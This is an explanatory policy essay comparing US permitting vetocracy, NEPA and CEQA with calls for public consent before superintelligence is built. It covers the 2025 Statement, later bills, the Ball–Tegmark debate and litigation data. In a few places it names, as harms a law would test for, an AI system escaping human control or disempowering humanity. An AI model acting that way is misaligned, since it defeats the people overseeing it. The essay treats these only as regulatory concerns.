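# Housing and energy permitting as a warning for public consent to superintelligence

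## Vetocracy, environmental review and the call for public consent to superintelligence

Vetocracy is the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's word for a system in which so many actors can block a decision that government cannot act. In the United States, writers often apply it to building, because an apartment block, a power line or a wind farm may need permits from several agencies and then have to survive a lawsuit before construction starts. The word is now used in the debate over artificial intelligence too. Since 2025 a large group of scientists and public figures has called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until conditions including public consent are met. Critics of AI regulation answer that such a rule would become a means of obstruction, as they say environmental review has.

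### Vetoes and majorities

Fukuyama set out the idea in *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (2013), an essay for The American Interest. He argued that American checks and balances had come to make "collective decision-making based on electoral majorities extremely difficult". One of his examples is the government shutdown of October 2013, in which a minority faction threatened the working of the whole government. His complaint would not obviously apply to a consent requirement (a rule that nobody may develop superintelligence until the public has agreed by some stated procedure), because such a rule might ask for a majority's agreement.

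Fukuyama contrasts the United States with Britain, where the Treasury writes the budget under the cabinet's instructions and the House of Commons votes it up or down, usually within a week or two. In Washington, the president only proposes a budget. Committees rework it over months, and individual members hold out for concessions because party leaders cannot compel them. Each stage at which a person or body can stop or stall a proposal is a veto point, and each gives lobbyists another chance to influence the outcome. The winners tend to be organized incumbents, meaning people or firms who benefit from the status quo and can mobilize to defend it. Fukuyama borrows the economist Mancur Olson's explanation that bankers or corn growers can organize easily, while the much larger public that pays for their privileges cannot.

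The courts add more veto points. Congress passed over two dozen major civil rights and environmental laws in the 1960s and 1970s. It did not trust the new agencies with full power to enforce them, so it let more people sue. According to the American Interest essay, private enforcement cases rose from fewer than a hundred a year in the late 1960s to more than 22,000 by the late 1990s.

The essay comes closest to discussing environmental review in its account of Oakland Harbor, which Fukuyama takes from the legal scholar Robert Kagan. In the 1970s the port began planning to dredge for larger container ships. The Army Corps of Engineers, the Environmental Protection Agency, two federal wildlife and fisheries services and their state counterparts all had to approve. Opponents sued over successive plans for disposing of the toxic mud, and the final plan came only in 1994, at many times the original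 cost estimate. The case shows the mechanism very clearly, but it is weak evidence of how often such delays happen, since Kagan used it as an illustration and Fukuyama does not count the harbors that were dredged on time.

Fukuyama (2014) returned to the theme in *America in Decay*, which starts from the US Forest Service, once the model of a bureaucracy staffed on merit. He adapted the essay from his book *Political Order and Political Decay*. According to City Journal's *Is American Government in Decay*, the book's closing chapters argue that special interests have too many chances to stop necessary and popular reforms. A collection on infrastructure in his magazine, The American Interest, blames America's slow building on a "system ruled by vetoes". Fukuyama accepts that markets left alone will not protect the environment, and he objects to using lawsuits to protect it, not to regulation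 itself.

George Tsebelis had already offered a more exact theory in *Veto Players* (2002), which defined a veto player as an actor who can stop a change from the status quo. In a simple version, policy is a point on a line from 0 to 10, and each veto player has a favorite point and accepts only moves that don't take policy farther from it. With players at 2, 5 and 8 and policy at 6, nothing can change, because any move down takes policy away from the player at 8 and any move up takes it away from the other two. If policy were at 10, all three would accept a move to 8. Policy is stuck whenever it lies between the two players who are farthest apart, so what matters is how far apart the players are, and counting them can mislead. Adding a fourth player at 4 makes no difference, while adding one at 0 extends the range in which policy is stuck.

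The theory can be hard to apply because a formal veto doesn't always give its holder the power to block a law. Congress can override a US president's veto, and British monarchs no longer use theirs. *The Calculus of Consensus Democracy* (2013), by Anthony McGann and Michael Latner, disputes the theory's prediction that democracies which share power widely will be inflexible.

### Twenty approvals

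Long chains of approval worry people because they can block most proposals even when each body usually agrees. If a proposal needs approval from 20 independent bodies and each approves 95 percent of the time, the chance that all of them approve is 0.95 to the power 20, or about 36 percent, so nearly two proposals in three fail. With five bodies, the chance of approval would be 77 percent. For 20 bodies to pass 90 percent of proposals, each would have to approve about 99.5 percent of the time.

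"Independent" here means that one body's refusal doesn't make another's more or less likely. Without that assumption, 20 bodies that each approve 95 percent of proposals could let through anywhere from 0 to 95 percent of them. If one proposal in twenty is plainly bad and all the bodies reject only those proposals, the other 95 percent pass. If exactly one body objects to each proposal, and the objections are spread evenly across the 20, each body still approves 95 percent of proposals but none pass.

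Real systems lie somewhere between. Suppose four in five proposals are routine, with each body approving 99 percent of them, and the rest are contested, with each body approving 79 percent. The average approval rate per body is still 95 percent. About 66 percent of all proposals now pass, including 82 percent of the routine ones but fewer than 1 percent of the contested ones. A system can therefore look tolerable on average and still block almost every contested proposal, and proposals for superintelligence would certainly be contested.

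The calculation also leaves out that bodies bargain and that a sponsor who loses could return with a better design. It ignores delay, so an approval after ten years counts the same as one after ten days. It omits proposals that sponsors never submit because they expect to lose, and it counts every refusal as a failure, although some refusals are correct.

### What environmental review was for

In the 1950s and 1960s the American problem was nearly the reverse. Under the Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956, the federal government paid about 90 percent of the cost of interstate highways and left much of the routing to state engineers, who often ran the roads through poor and Black neighborhoods. Interstate 94 cut through Rondo in Saint Paul, and Interstate 95 through Overtown in Miami. Residents could speak at hearings on urban routes, but the only effects the law told officials to consider were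 economic.

In January 1969, an offshore well on a federal lease near Santa Barbara blew out and fouled miles of California coast, adding to the grievances over roads. Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) that December, and President Nixon signed it on January 1, 1970. Fukuyama dislikes what followed, but in the American Interest essay he acknowledges that progressives turned to the courts because they distrusted agencies that had run segregated schools or that big business had captured.

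NEPA makes federal agencies study environmental effects before they act. Acting includes funding a project, leasing federal land and granting a permit, so a private project comes under the law when it needs one of those. The agency begins by choosing one of three tracks:

- A categorical exclusion covers types of action that the agency has already found to be normally harmless, such as resurfacing a road. It involves little paperwork.
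- An environmental assessment is a shorter study for cases where the effects are uncertain. It ends either in a finding of no significant impact or in a decision to do the full study.
- An environmental impact statement (EIS) is the full study, for actions with significant effects.

In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported an official estimate that about 95 percent of NEPA reviews were exclusions, under 5 percent were assessments and under 1 percent were EISs. The public argument about NEPA is therefore largely about fewer than one review in a hundred, though those reviews cover many of the biggest projects.

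On the EIS track, the agency announces its intention and invites comment on what to study. It has traditionally then published a draft comparing the project with alternatives, including doing nothing, and given the public at least 45 days to comment. The agency answers the comments in a final version and signs a record of decision stating what it chose and why. In 2025 the White House withdrew the government-wide rules that had set these steps since 1978, and some agencies' own procedures no longer require them to publish a draft.

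The public does not consent to anything at any point in this sequence. An agency can receive ten thousand hostile letters, answer them and still approve the project. The Supreme Court held in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) that NEPA prescribes a process but does not dictate the result. Opponents get their leverage afterwards, by suing under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs how federal agencies make decisions. A judge who finds the study inadequate can send it back and may halt work in the meantime. The plaintiff has no veto in Tsebelis's terms, but may win a delay long enough to end a project whose investors will not wait. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what a study must cover, which should reduce opponents' leverage. Researchers still disagree about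 how much delay NEPA causes.

California passed its own version, the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), in 1970. It applies more widely than NEPA because the state's supreme court, in *Friends of Mammoth* (1972), read it to cover private projects that need a public permit. An apartment building that NEPA would never cover can therefore be subject to CEQA because it needs a city permit. CEQA does not apply to by-right approvals, which officials must grant without a hearing when a project meets written rules. Where officials do have discretion, they first check whether the project is exempt. If it isn't, they conduct an initial study, which leads either to a "negative declaration" that the project will do no significant harm or to a full environmental impact report.

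CEQA generally requires the full report if there is substantial evidence for a "fair argument" that the project may do significant harm, even if other evidence contradicts it. Unlike NEPA, CEQA also constrains the final decision. Officials must adopt feasible measures to reduce significant harm, or explain in writing why the project's benefits outweigh the harm that remains. CEQA is enforced mostly through lawsuits, which opponents usually have to file within 30 or 35 days of the official notice.

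### The Statement on Superintelligence

The call for public consent to superintelligence began with a short statement. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, released it on October 22, 2025, calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The signers want a conditional ban, to be lifted only once there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, along with "strong public buy-in".

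The signers are a deliberately varied group. The institute's announcement, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, is dated later than the launch it describes. It lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell alongside Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, a papal adviser, five Nobel laureates and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. An early report by the conservative group Turning Point USA gave more than 29,000 signatures, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* soon put the number above 50,000. Because the signers chose to take part, the total is weak evidence of what share of the public agrees.

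Even the definition of what would be banned varies slightly between texts. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reprinted the Statement's preamble, which describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. Hardin's announcement uses "most cognitive tasks" and omits "significantly". The difference matters little in a petition, but in a statute it could determine whether a given system is legal.

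The larger gap is in the public condition. The Statement names no procedure for establishing "strong public buy-in". It does not specify whether the electorate is Americans or everyone, what the question would be, what margin is needed or which official would declare the result. It is also unclear whether the ban must end once both conditions hold, since "not lifted before" sets only a minimum. Some of the Statement's supporters hardly mention the public condition. Russell, in a comment that Hardin quotes, called the Statement "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which describes only the scientific condition. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that AI developers had never asked humanity whether this was OK and that the institute had, though it had polled only Americans.

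The Statement's declared aim was to show how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Proposing a particular voting procedure would probably have reduced the number of signatures, and the job of drafting one fell to legislators.

### What legislators have proposed since

As of early December 2026, no legislature appears to have taken up a procedure for public consent to superintelligence. The bills that come closest would not give the decision to the public.

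Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in March and quoted the Statement in its findings. The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes laws that meet certain terms, including federal approval of AI products before release, and until one of those laws expressly ends the moratorium. Lifting the moratorium this way would require the agreement of Congress. The moratorium is also less binding than it looks, because a later Congress could repeal it by ordinary statute without meeting any of the terms.

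In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further. A press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI until a new regulator has written safety rules. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, provides for a cabinet-level agency, an expert advisory board and prison terms of up to 20 years, but no stage at which the public agrees or refuses. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that companies would submit plans before development and get the agency's final approval before public deployment.

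In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill to ban superintelligence on September 8, 2026. More than 70 members of both houses asked the prime minister to support it, but the government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Its prospects were already poor, because private members' bills very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). ControlAI, the campaign group that drew up the bill, has published a draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. It carries sentences of up to life imprisonment and has no clause for lifting the ban, so Parliament would have to repeal it.

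Only one passage in these texts lets members of the public decide something themselves, and it concerns buildings. The U.S. Senate bill's terms for ending the moratorium include a guarantee that affected communities can "approve or reject" each new data center.

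## The argument that AI consent rules would go the way of environmental review

People who wanted AI regulated were the first to compare AI rules with environmental review. From about 2016, researchers worried about bias in software proposed that organizations write an "algorithmic impact statement" before using it. *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage* (2022) traces the idea to the environmental impact statements required for construction projects.

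Others wanted to copy particular features of NEPA. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) points to the duty to answer every public comment, which helped open up closed agencies. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) stresses that people harmed by an agency's decision can sue, and argues that such relationships matter more than the contents of the assessment form. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law article that first appeared in 2019, draws on California's environmental review law to propose a "Human Impact Statement" that would commit companies to preventing discrimination as well as reporting on it.

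These proposals offer study, explanation and a chance to object, which is less than consent. But they include the features of environmental review that critics blame most for delay, so the critics had some reason to expect the same results.

### The burden of proof

Dean Ball, who later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, compared AI assessments to environmental review in *On Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in June 2024. He argued that the word "impact" suggests a blow, so demanding an impact assessment assumes that the thing being assessed will do harm. In his account, environmental law had made that assumption about construction since the 1970s, and requiring projects to prove their innocence had made it harder to build in America. He argued that algorithmic assessments would extend the same "endlessly process-based prison"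 to software.

Ball's description is too strong for NEPA, since most federal actions escape detailed study and a harmful project can still win approval. California's "fair argument" test comes closer to a presumption of guilt. A consent requirement would fit Ball's description exactly, because development would be illegal until someone persuaded the public to allow it. Supporters of the requirement would accept the description and reply that superintelligence, unlike an apartment block, deserves that suspicion.

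Ball made a more practical objection in a later Hyperdimensional essay, *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*. He conceded that an assessment makes some sense for a bank training a simple model to approve loans, because the bank knows what the model is for and its old records may well reflect discrimination. He then imagined a dentist who asks a general AI model to fill in forms. Within a minute the model has also redesigned the office's paperwork and built a pricing system. Ball argued that a law like the one Colorado had passed would require the dentist to describe the model's purpose and intended uses before deploying it, even though the dentist could learn those only by using it. One reader replied that a dentist who understood the system so poorly shouldn't be rebuilding a business around it.

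Ball describes the same circle in his case against banning superintelligence. In November 2025 he debated Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which organized the Statement on Superintelligence. Ball said that speculation cannot show whether superintelligence is safe, so researchers would have to build large parts of it in a constrained setting to find out (transcript published by the host, Shapira, in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*). He said a ban would leave that work to a specially sanctioned group, creating a monopoly or perhaps a government cartel.

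Permitting is easier in this respect, because engineers can study a bridge's effect on a river without building part of it. If Ball is right, a ban that waits for proof of safety could prevent anyone from producing the proof, and its drafters would have to specify what research may continue, who may do it and who watches them. Tegmark answers that other industries already manage this. Drug companies run clinical trials before they may sell a drug, and laboratories handling dangerous pathogens need special facilities and advance approval.

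### Choosing the comparison

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes the blog Maximum Progress, made the fullest version of the environmental argument in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (April 2024). He thinks governments' incentives reward short-term gains, military competition and favors to small, well-organized groups. Advocates can sometimes overcome those incentives, as the environmental movement of the 1970s did spectacularly when it won NEPA, a law that constrained the federal government itself. But the incentives returned, and Tabarrok wrote that oil and gas projects got exemptions that solar and wind farms didn't, while the paperwork hurt a clean-fuel startup far more than it hurt Shell. In his account, a law meant to protect the environment became a barrier to cutting carbon emissions. He concluded that advocates of AI safety "should not expect to do much better", especially as many of them want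 the government to permit AI models the way it permits construction.

Tabarrok also offered an example from AI. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted an old remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Tabarrok concluded that politicians use fear of AI to promote causes they already care about.

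The best reply came from a commenter, tlevin, who wrote that Tabarrok had shown that governments will regulate AI badly by default, but not that a particular rule would do harm. Tabarrok answered that the environmentalists had also asked for specific powers and got them, and that others later used those powers for different purposes. Tlevin replied that this argument works only if NEPA is a better guide to AI policy than successful regulations such as the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded gasoline and ozone-depleting CFCs.

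Neither Tabarrok nor Tegmark counted how often regulation backfires; each relied on a few famous laws. Different parts of a consent requirement resemble different laws. The prohibition resembles the ban on CFCs, since it forbids everyone to make a particular thing and gives outsiders few chances to interfere. The procedure for lifting it resembles permitting, because someone must apply, someone must judge the application, and the losers will try to challenge the decision in court. Tabarrok's warning therefore applies mainly to that procedure. The CFC comparison is imperfect because CFC manufacturers could sell substitutes. Tegmark believes "controllable tools" for medicine, driving and science could substitute for superintelligence, but how well they would do so is disputed.

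Another commenter, Mjreard, thought Tabarrok was comparing against the wrong alternative. Mjreard argued that bad energy policy was coming anyway, and that the people who pushed Germany to fund solar research in the early 2000s still did a great deal of good without having to support the restrictions on nuclear power. By the same reasoning, a narrow AI rule should be compared with worse AI rules rather than with no rules at all. This is a fair point about where to spend effort, but it assumes that politicians would keep the rule narrow.

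### Could Congress repair a bad rule?

James Pethokoukis, a writer on technology and growth, argues in *The negative feedback loop that could “doom” AI* that NEPA's drawbacks were obvious almost from the beginning, yet half a century later reformers were still making only minor changes to it. This suggests that correcting an AI law after seeing how it works would also be slow.

His best-known example is the Tellico Dam in Tennessee, which he says NEPA held up over a small fish, the snail darter. A NEPA lawsuit did halt the dam for a time in the early 1970s, but the snail darter case, which reached the Supreme Court in 1978, arose under the Endangered Species Act. Congress exempted the dam the following year. It had done something similar in 1973 for the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, another of his examples, by declaring that the project needed no further NEPA review. So Congress could act quickly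 for a single large project with powerful supporters, while leaving the law in place for everyone else. This supports Tabarrok's complaint about favored groups better than it supports the idea that nobody can overcome a veto.

Recent events also weaken the claim that NEPA is beyond repair. After the White House's withdrawal of regulations and the Supreme Court's decision in 2025, the House was considering a much larger change in November 2026. In a critical memo, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, Bookbinder (2026) says that the bill "effectively repeals" NEPA, in part by making the rest of it unenforceable in court. In *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), a group of legal scholars urged the House to reject the bill because earlier reforms were already working, citing a median time of 2.2 years for full impact statements in 2024, 28 percent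 less than in 2020. Opponents have reason to stress how far the bill goes, but a law that Congress may largely undo after 56 years is not permanent, although 56 years would be a very long time in AI.

Gregory Dickinson and Kevin Frazier argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (2025) that laws like these last because a new statute creates compliance work, and the people who do that work become a constituency for keeping it. They cite NEPA's impact statements, which they say cost $250,000 to $2 million on average and persist although the government knows little about their costs and benefits. That sum would be trivial for a company building a large data center, but the delay costs more. Ball also fears early mistakes. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that his big concern was locking society into "some suboptimal dynamic".

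Dickinson and Frazier recommend a sunset clause, under which a law expires unless legislators renew it. This is sensible for most regulation, but if a consent requirement expired, superintelligence would become legal whether or not the public had agreed. A company that expected to lose a vote could wait for the law to expire. A drafter worried about permanence could instead require a new vote, or a review of the procedure, every few years.

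### Delay and incumbents

The comparison with permitting combines two separate claims, that consent rules cause delay and that they favor organized incumbents. A two-year halt for every developer would cause delay without favoring any of them. Requiring a safety file so elaborate that only the three richest companies could complete it might delay those companies by a week and keep everyone else out permanently.

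Delay alone is a weak objection to the Statement because its signers want superintelligence to wait, whereas people who want homes built don't want permits to take years. The objection is stronger if the delay outlasts the reasons for it or if the rule stops systems that nobody meant to stop. Stopping those systems would be expensive. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that a new model earns good margins only in its first few months, so each week of delay shortens the period in which a company can recover its costs. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objected to the Sanders–Casar ban because more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific discoveries (ITIF, 2026). Slower discovery would be a real loss too, and its size depends on how much of the benefit ordinary AI could deliver without superintelligence.

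The claim about incumbents is more complicated because it covers both people whose income AI threatens and the leading AI companies. In the debate Ball said that useful AI would challenge "many entrenched economic actors", who would use a licensing body as a "cudgel to prevent technological change". Tabarrok names copyright holders and drivers' unions. As for the AI companies, Pethokoukis cites the law professor Eric Goldman, who expects compliance costs to reduce the industry to a few large firms. Regulators would then intervene again because those firms were so powerful, raising costs further.

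A general ban would seem to hurt the leading companies most, since they are closest to doing what it forbids. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in the LessWrong discussion of Tabarrok's essay. He accepted that regulation often fails to work as intended and opposed regulating AI more just for the sake of it. But he thought companies would find a pause harder to capture than a complicated system of tests and safeguards, which could exempt the big laboratories that most needed to stop. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that he had seen very little writing on how captured regulation might make AI more dangerous. Kokotajlo's point supports a simple prohibition, but it applies less to the procedure for ending one, where a company could lobby over the wording of the question or spend heavily on the campaign.

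Late in the debate, Ball compared two ways of approving new AI models. In the first, the Supreme Court would vote publicly on each model, and the only question would be whether it was likely to take over the world. Ball wouldn't support such a law, but he wouldn't worry about the results either, because he imagined a harmless model getting all nine votes. In the second, a board of union representatives and other stakeholders would decide whether the model would be good for the economy, might eliminate jobs or could be dangerous. Ball thought that board might block a very beneficial system. Tegmark agreed that this could happen, and said he would be happy to start by requiring only that a company make a good quantitative case that its system won't overthrow the U.S. government.

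The board's voting rule also affects how often it blocks proposals. If each of nine members independently had a one-in-five chance of objecting, the board would block about 2 percent of proposals by majority vote, but about 87 percent if every member had a veto. Ball's board is therefore most dangerous when any single interest can stop a model, or when many members share an objection, as they might over jobs.

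As with the stakeholder board, nobody can make voters answer only the question on the ballot. Tegmark said the Statement's signers had very different motives. Mike Mullen, the retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs, feared losing control of the technology. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders feared that workers would come to depend on handouts, and religious leaders were concerned for human dignity. If voters refused superintelligence because it would take their jobs, Ball would see the failure he had predicted, while supporters of consent could say that the public had been asked and had answered. They would disagree about what the public is entitled to refuse, which evidence from housing can't settle.

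Some critics in 2026 worried more about the power of a single official. The Cato Institute (2026) argued that an approval agency for AI, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), would probably punish companies that the government disliked. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both (Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). This was close to the opposite of vetocracy, since one department acted immediately. In another analysis, the Cato Institute criticized the government's approach for lacking the published reasons and opportunities for appeal that even a strict vetting law would bring. The left-leaning Center for American Progress wanted judicial review and a possible override by Congress. Each of these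 protections can also be used to cause delay, but a drafter who removes them all to avoid repeating NEPA would be left with something like the June order.

In August, Pethokoukis (2026) restated his case in *AI frontier models as America's new frontier*, writing that the safety establishment is "already printing the permission slips". He identified it with the people who had called for social upheaval to stop climate change. But some people want both easier building and strict limits on superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, founded Balsa Research, a nonprofit whose causes have included reforming NEPA and housing rules. He argues that the two risks differ in kind, and that the Statement asks developers not to build one thing that might kill everyone while leaving ordinary AI alone. Tegmark similarly argues that society can learn from its mistakes with cars and fire,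 but not with a technology for which one mistake is too many. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, grants that calls to head off speculative AI risks can look a lot like the calls that led to the over-regulation of nuclear energy.

### A goal before a definition

Ball first argued in the debate that a ban would need a legal definition of superintelligence, and that any definition would "end up banning many things that we would want". He imagined an AI that had largely solved mathematics, had sped up many sciences and AI research itself, and was better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning. He expected such a system by about 2030 and thought it need not be dangerous.

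Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence at all. It could describe the harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or escaping human control, and require companies to show independent experts that their systems won't cause them. He compared this to drug approval, citing thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. He said that it had injured over a hundred thousand American babies, but the total was nearer 10,000 worldwide. Few were in the United States, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve the drug. The correct history supports his argument better, because the delay prevented a disaster in the United States.

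Ball answered that regulators don't usually ask for proof of a negative. Aviation authorities check that parts such as turbine blades meet written standards, rather than making the manufacturer prove that a plane will never crash. Nobody knows what the equivalent standards would be for a system that can do almost anything. He also remarked that Tegmark had replaced a ban with a licensing system. This matters for consent because in Tegmark's version experts decide and the public never votes. A safety regulator may be able to do without a definition of superintelligence, but voters would need to know what they were being asked to allow.

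Other defenders of the Statement said that definitions could come later. Tegmark called its vagueness deliberate and said that people rightly demanded a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball thought child labor far easier to define and regulate. The blogger Scott Alexander, whose reply Mowshowitz summarizes, said that vague statements of intent let people learn that others share their concern and then work out specific plans. He also asked why the version of the policy Ball imagined would be worse than doing nothing. Ball said that the "until proven safe" part troubled him, and that he would have kept quiet about a statement that simply opposed ever building superintelligence.

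Alexander and Mowshowitz are right that a petition can leave the details open, since it binds nobody. NEPA shows what can happen when a legislature does the same. The statute is only a few pages long, and Congress largely left agencies and judges to decide what an adequate impact statement contains and what happens when one falls short. Much of the delay critics complain about comes from those later decisions.

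### What the definitions would have banned

Part of Ball's example came true years early. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 of its AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Other famous problems were solved that autumn. We can now ask which definitions would have stopped this work.

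The Statement's 2025 preamble would not have covered a system that is superhuman at mathematics and coding but worse than people at plenty of other work, because its wording is "essentially all" cognitive tasks. Ball's prediction fails on this wording. The looser wording in the institute's own announcement, "most cognitive tasks", is harder to apply because the answer would depend on how somebody counted tasks.

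The definition in the 2026 ban proposal comes much closer to confirming his fear. Sanders and Casar would prohibit any system that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The summary doesn't specify whether that means an average person's performance or the best expert's, or how broad the range must be. On an ordinary reading, the definition would cover Ball's harmless mathematician and probably AI products already on sale when Sanders announced the bill. An alternative test in the proposal, which resembles Tegmark's approach, is whether the system could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". That test alone wouldn't cover the mathematician, but an agency would need a way to measure the ability before any system demonstrated it.

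A definition of superintelligence can cover useful systems, as Ball warned, but he was wrong that every definition must. Strict wording risks applying too late, because a law may be unable to stop a system that already clearly outperforms everyone at everything. Drafters should therefore check which existing systems a definition would ban, and repeat the check every year, since loose wording will cover more systems over time.

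Some proposals avoid describing abilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would limit the computation used to train a model, and inspectors would enforce the limit by tracking AI chips. Counting calculations is much easier than measuring intelligence. But Dickinson and Frazier point out that ordinary models soon pass thresholds meant for exceptional ones, and according to the draft treaty itself, new development methods could make its limits less effective. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should instead cover large AI developers, whatever models they build. An agency would then know whom to supervise, but a ballot would still have to describe what the company was asking to build.

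## How much federal environmental review delays clean energy

Maxwell Tabarrok's warning about AI rests partly on the claim that the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a law meant to protect the environment, now delays solar and wind farms. Researchers trying to measure the delay have reported two lawsuit rates that seem contradictory but can both be right, because they are shares of different totals. One pair found that opponents sue over about one in 450 NEPA reviews, while another found lawsuits against nearly two-thirds of large solar projects.

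### One in 450 and two in three

John Ruple and Kayla Race published the lower figure, one lawsuit per 450 reviews, in 2020. They examined 1,499 federal court cases and concluded that critics may overstate the burden of NEPA lawsuits. Their rate counts all NEPA reviews, including categorical exclusions, the lightest kind. These cover minor work such as resurfacing a road, which almost nobody sues over, so including them makes the rate much lower. Agencies complete roughly 100,000 reviews a year, according to *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* (2025), a report from the research institute Resources for the Future, so a rate of one in 450 would mean about 220 lawsuits a year.

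*NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) excludes small reviews and covers 355 large projects, 184 in transport and 171 in energy, that completed a full EIS between 2010 and 2018. Of these, 28 percent faced lawsuits filed before development began. The rate was 31 percent for transmission lines, 38 percent for wind farms, 50 percent for pipelines and nearly two-thirds for solar. About nine in ten of these disputes included a NEPA claim, and the rest relied on other environmental laws.

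The lower figure, one in 450, is a poor measure of how often opponents sue over big projects. Bennon and Wilson mention White House data on more than 1,400 impact statements over eight years, or about 175 a year. If opponents had sued once over each of these and over nothing else, there would have been about 175 lawsuits a year, still fewer than 220. The figure is therefore consistent with almost any level of litigation against projects that need an EIS, including lawsuits against all of them.

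The 28 percent risk does not apply to federal decisions in general, because so few of them need an EIS. *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* covers renewable projects that completed either an EIS or a lighter study between 2009 and 2023, so it allows a comparison between the two.

| Source | What it counts | Share taken to court |
|---|---|---|
| Ruple and Race | All NEPA reviews | 0.2% |
| *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* | 41 solar, wind and geothermal projects with an environmental assessment | 7% |
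| Bennon and Wilson | 355 large energy and transport projects with an EIS | 28% |
| *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* | 32 solar projects with an EIS | 38% |
| *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* | 16 wind projects with an EIS | 50% |

The two studies of large projects still differ on solar, 64 percent versus 38 percent, probably in large part because they cover different years. In 2010 the Interior Department put a group of renewable projects on a "fast track" so that developers could start building by September 30, 2011, and qualify for federal loan guarantees. Plaintiffs sued over ten of the solar projects and three of the wind projects, alleging rushed studies and poor consultation with tribes. After early 2014 there were almost no new lawsuits against the Bureau of Land Management, which had approved most of these projects. *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* says there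 were none, but one of its notes records a suit by the Colorado River Indian Tribes that December. Bennon and Wilson's data end in 2018, so the fast-track years have more weight in their solar rate.

These groups are also very small. Lawsuits against eight of 16 wind projects are compatible with an underlying risk anywhere from about one in four to three in four, so wind's apparent lead over solar is weak evidence of a real difference.

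### How long the reviews take

Lawsuits usually follow the review, which itself can take years. In *How Long Does It Take?*, another Resources for the Future report, Fraas and colleagues (2025) timed the same 32 solar and 16 wind projects from the notice that opens a formal EIS to the decision that closes it. Solar projects averaged 27 months and wind projects 45, compared with 54 months for all project types across all federal agencies. Solar and wind reviews were therefore faster than average, which weakens the claim that NEPA singles out clean energy.

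Review times varied widely around these averages. Half of the 16 wind projects finished review in one to two years. If those eight averaged 18 months, the other eight must have averaged 72 for the overall average to be 45. About a third of the solar projects also took longer than two years. Fraas and colleagues suggest that the slow minority probably gets disproportionate attention in arguments about permitting. But developers can't know in advance which group a project will fall into, and lenders have to allow for a long review.

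Fraas and colleagues attribute four of 11 long solar reviews to changes of design or ownership, including bankruptcies, at a time when photovoltaic panels were displacing an older technology that uses the sun's heat. In four others, developers redesigned and shrank their projects in response to environmental or tribal objections. The agency's own process delayed the remaining three, and only those delays were plainly wasted time. Whether the four redesigns prompted by objections were a drawback of NEPA or the law working as intended depends on what they protected, which the timing data don't show.

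The formal review is also only part of the time a project takes. Of 21 solar projects with a known application date, 12 waited more than two years for the notice that officially starts the review, and some of that time was probably spent on NEPA questions too. After approval, nine of 24 surviving solar projects and seven of 14 wind projects took four years or more to begin operating, or had not yet begun. None of the 16 solar projects with complete records went from first application to full operation in under five years.

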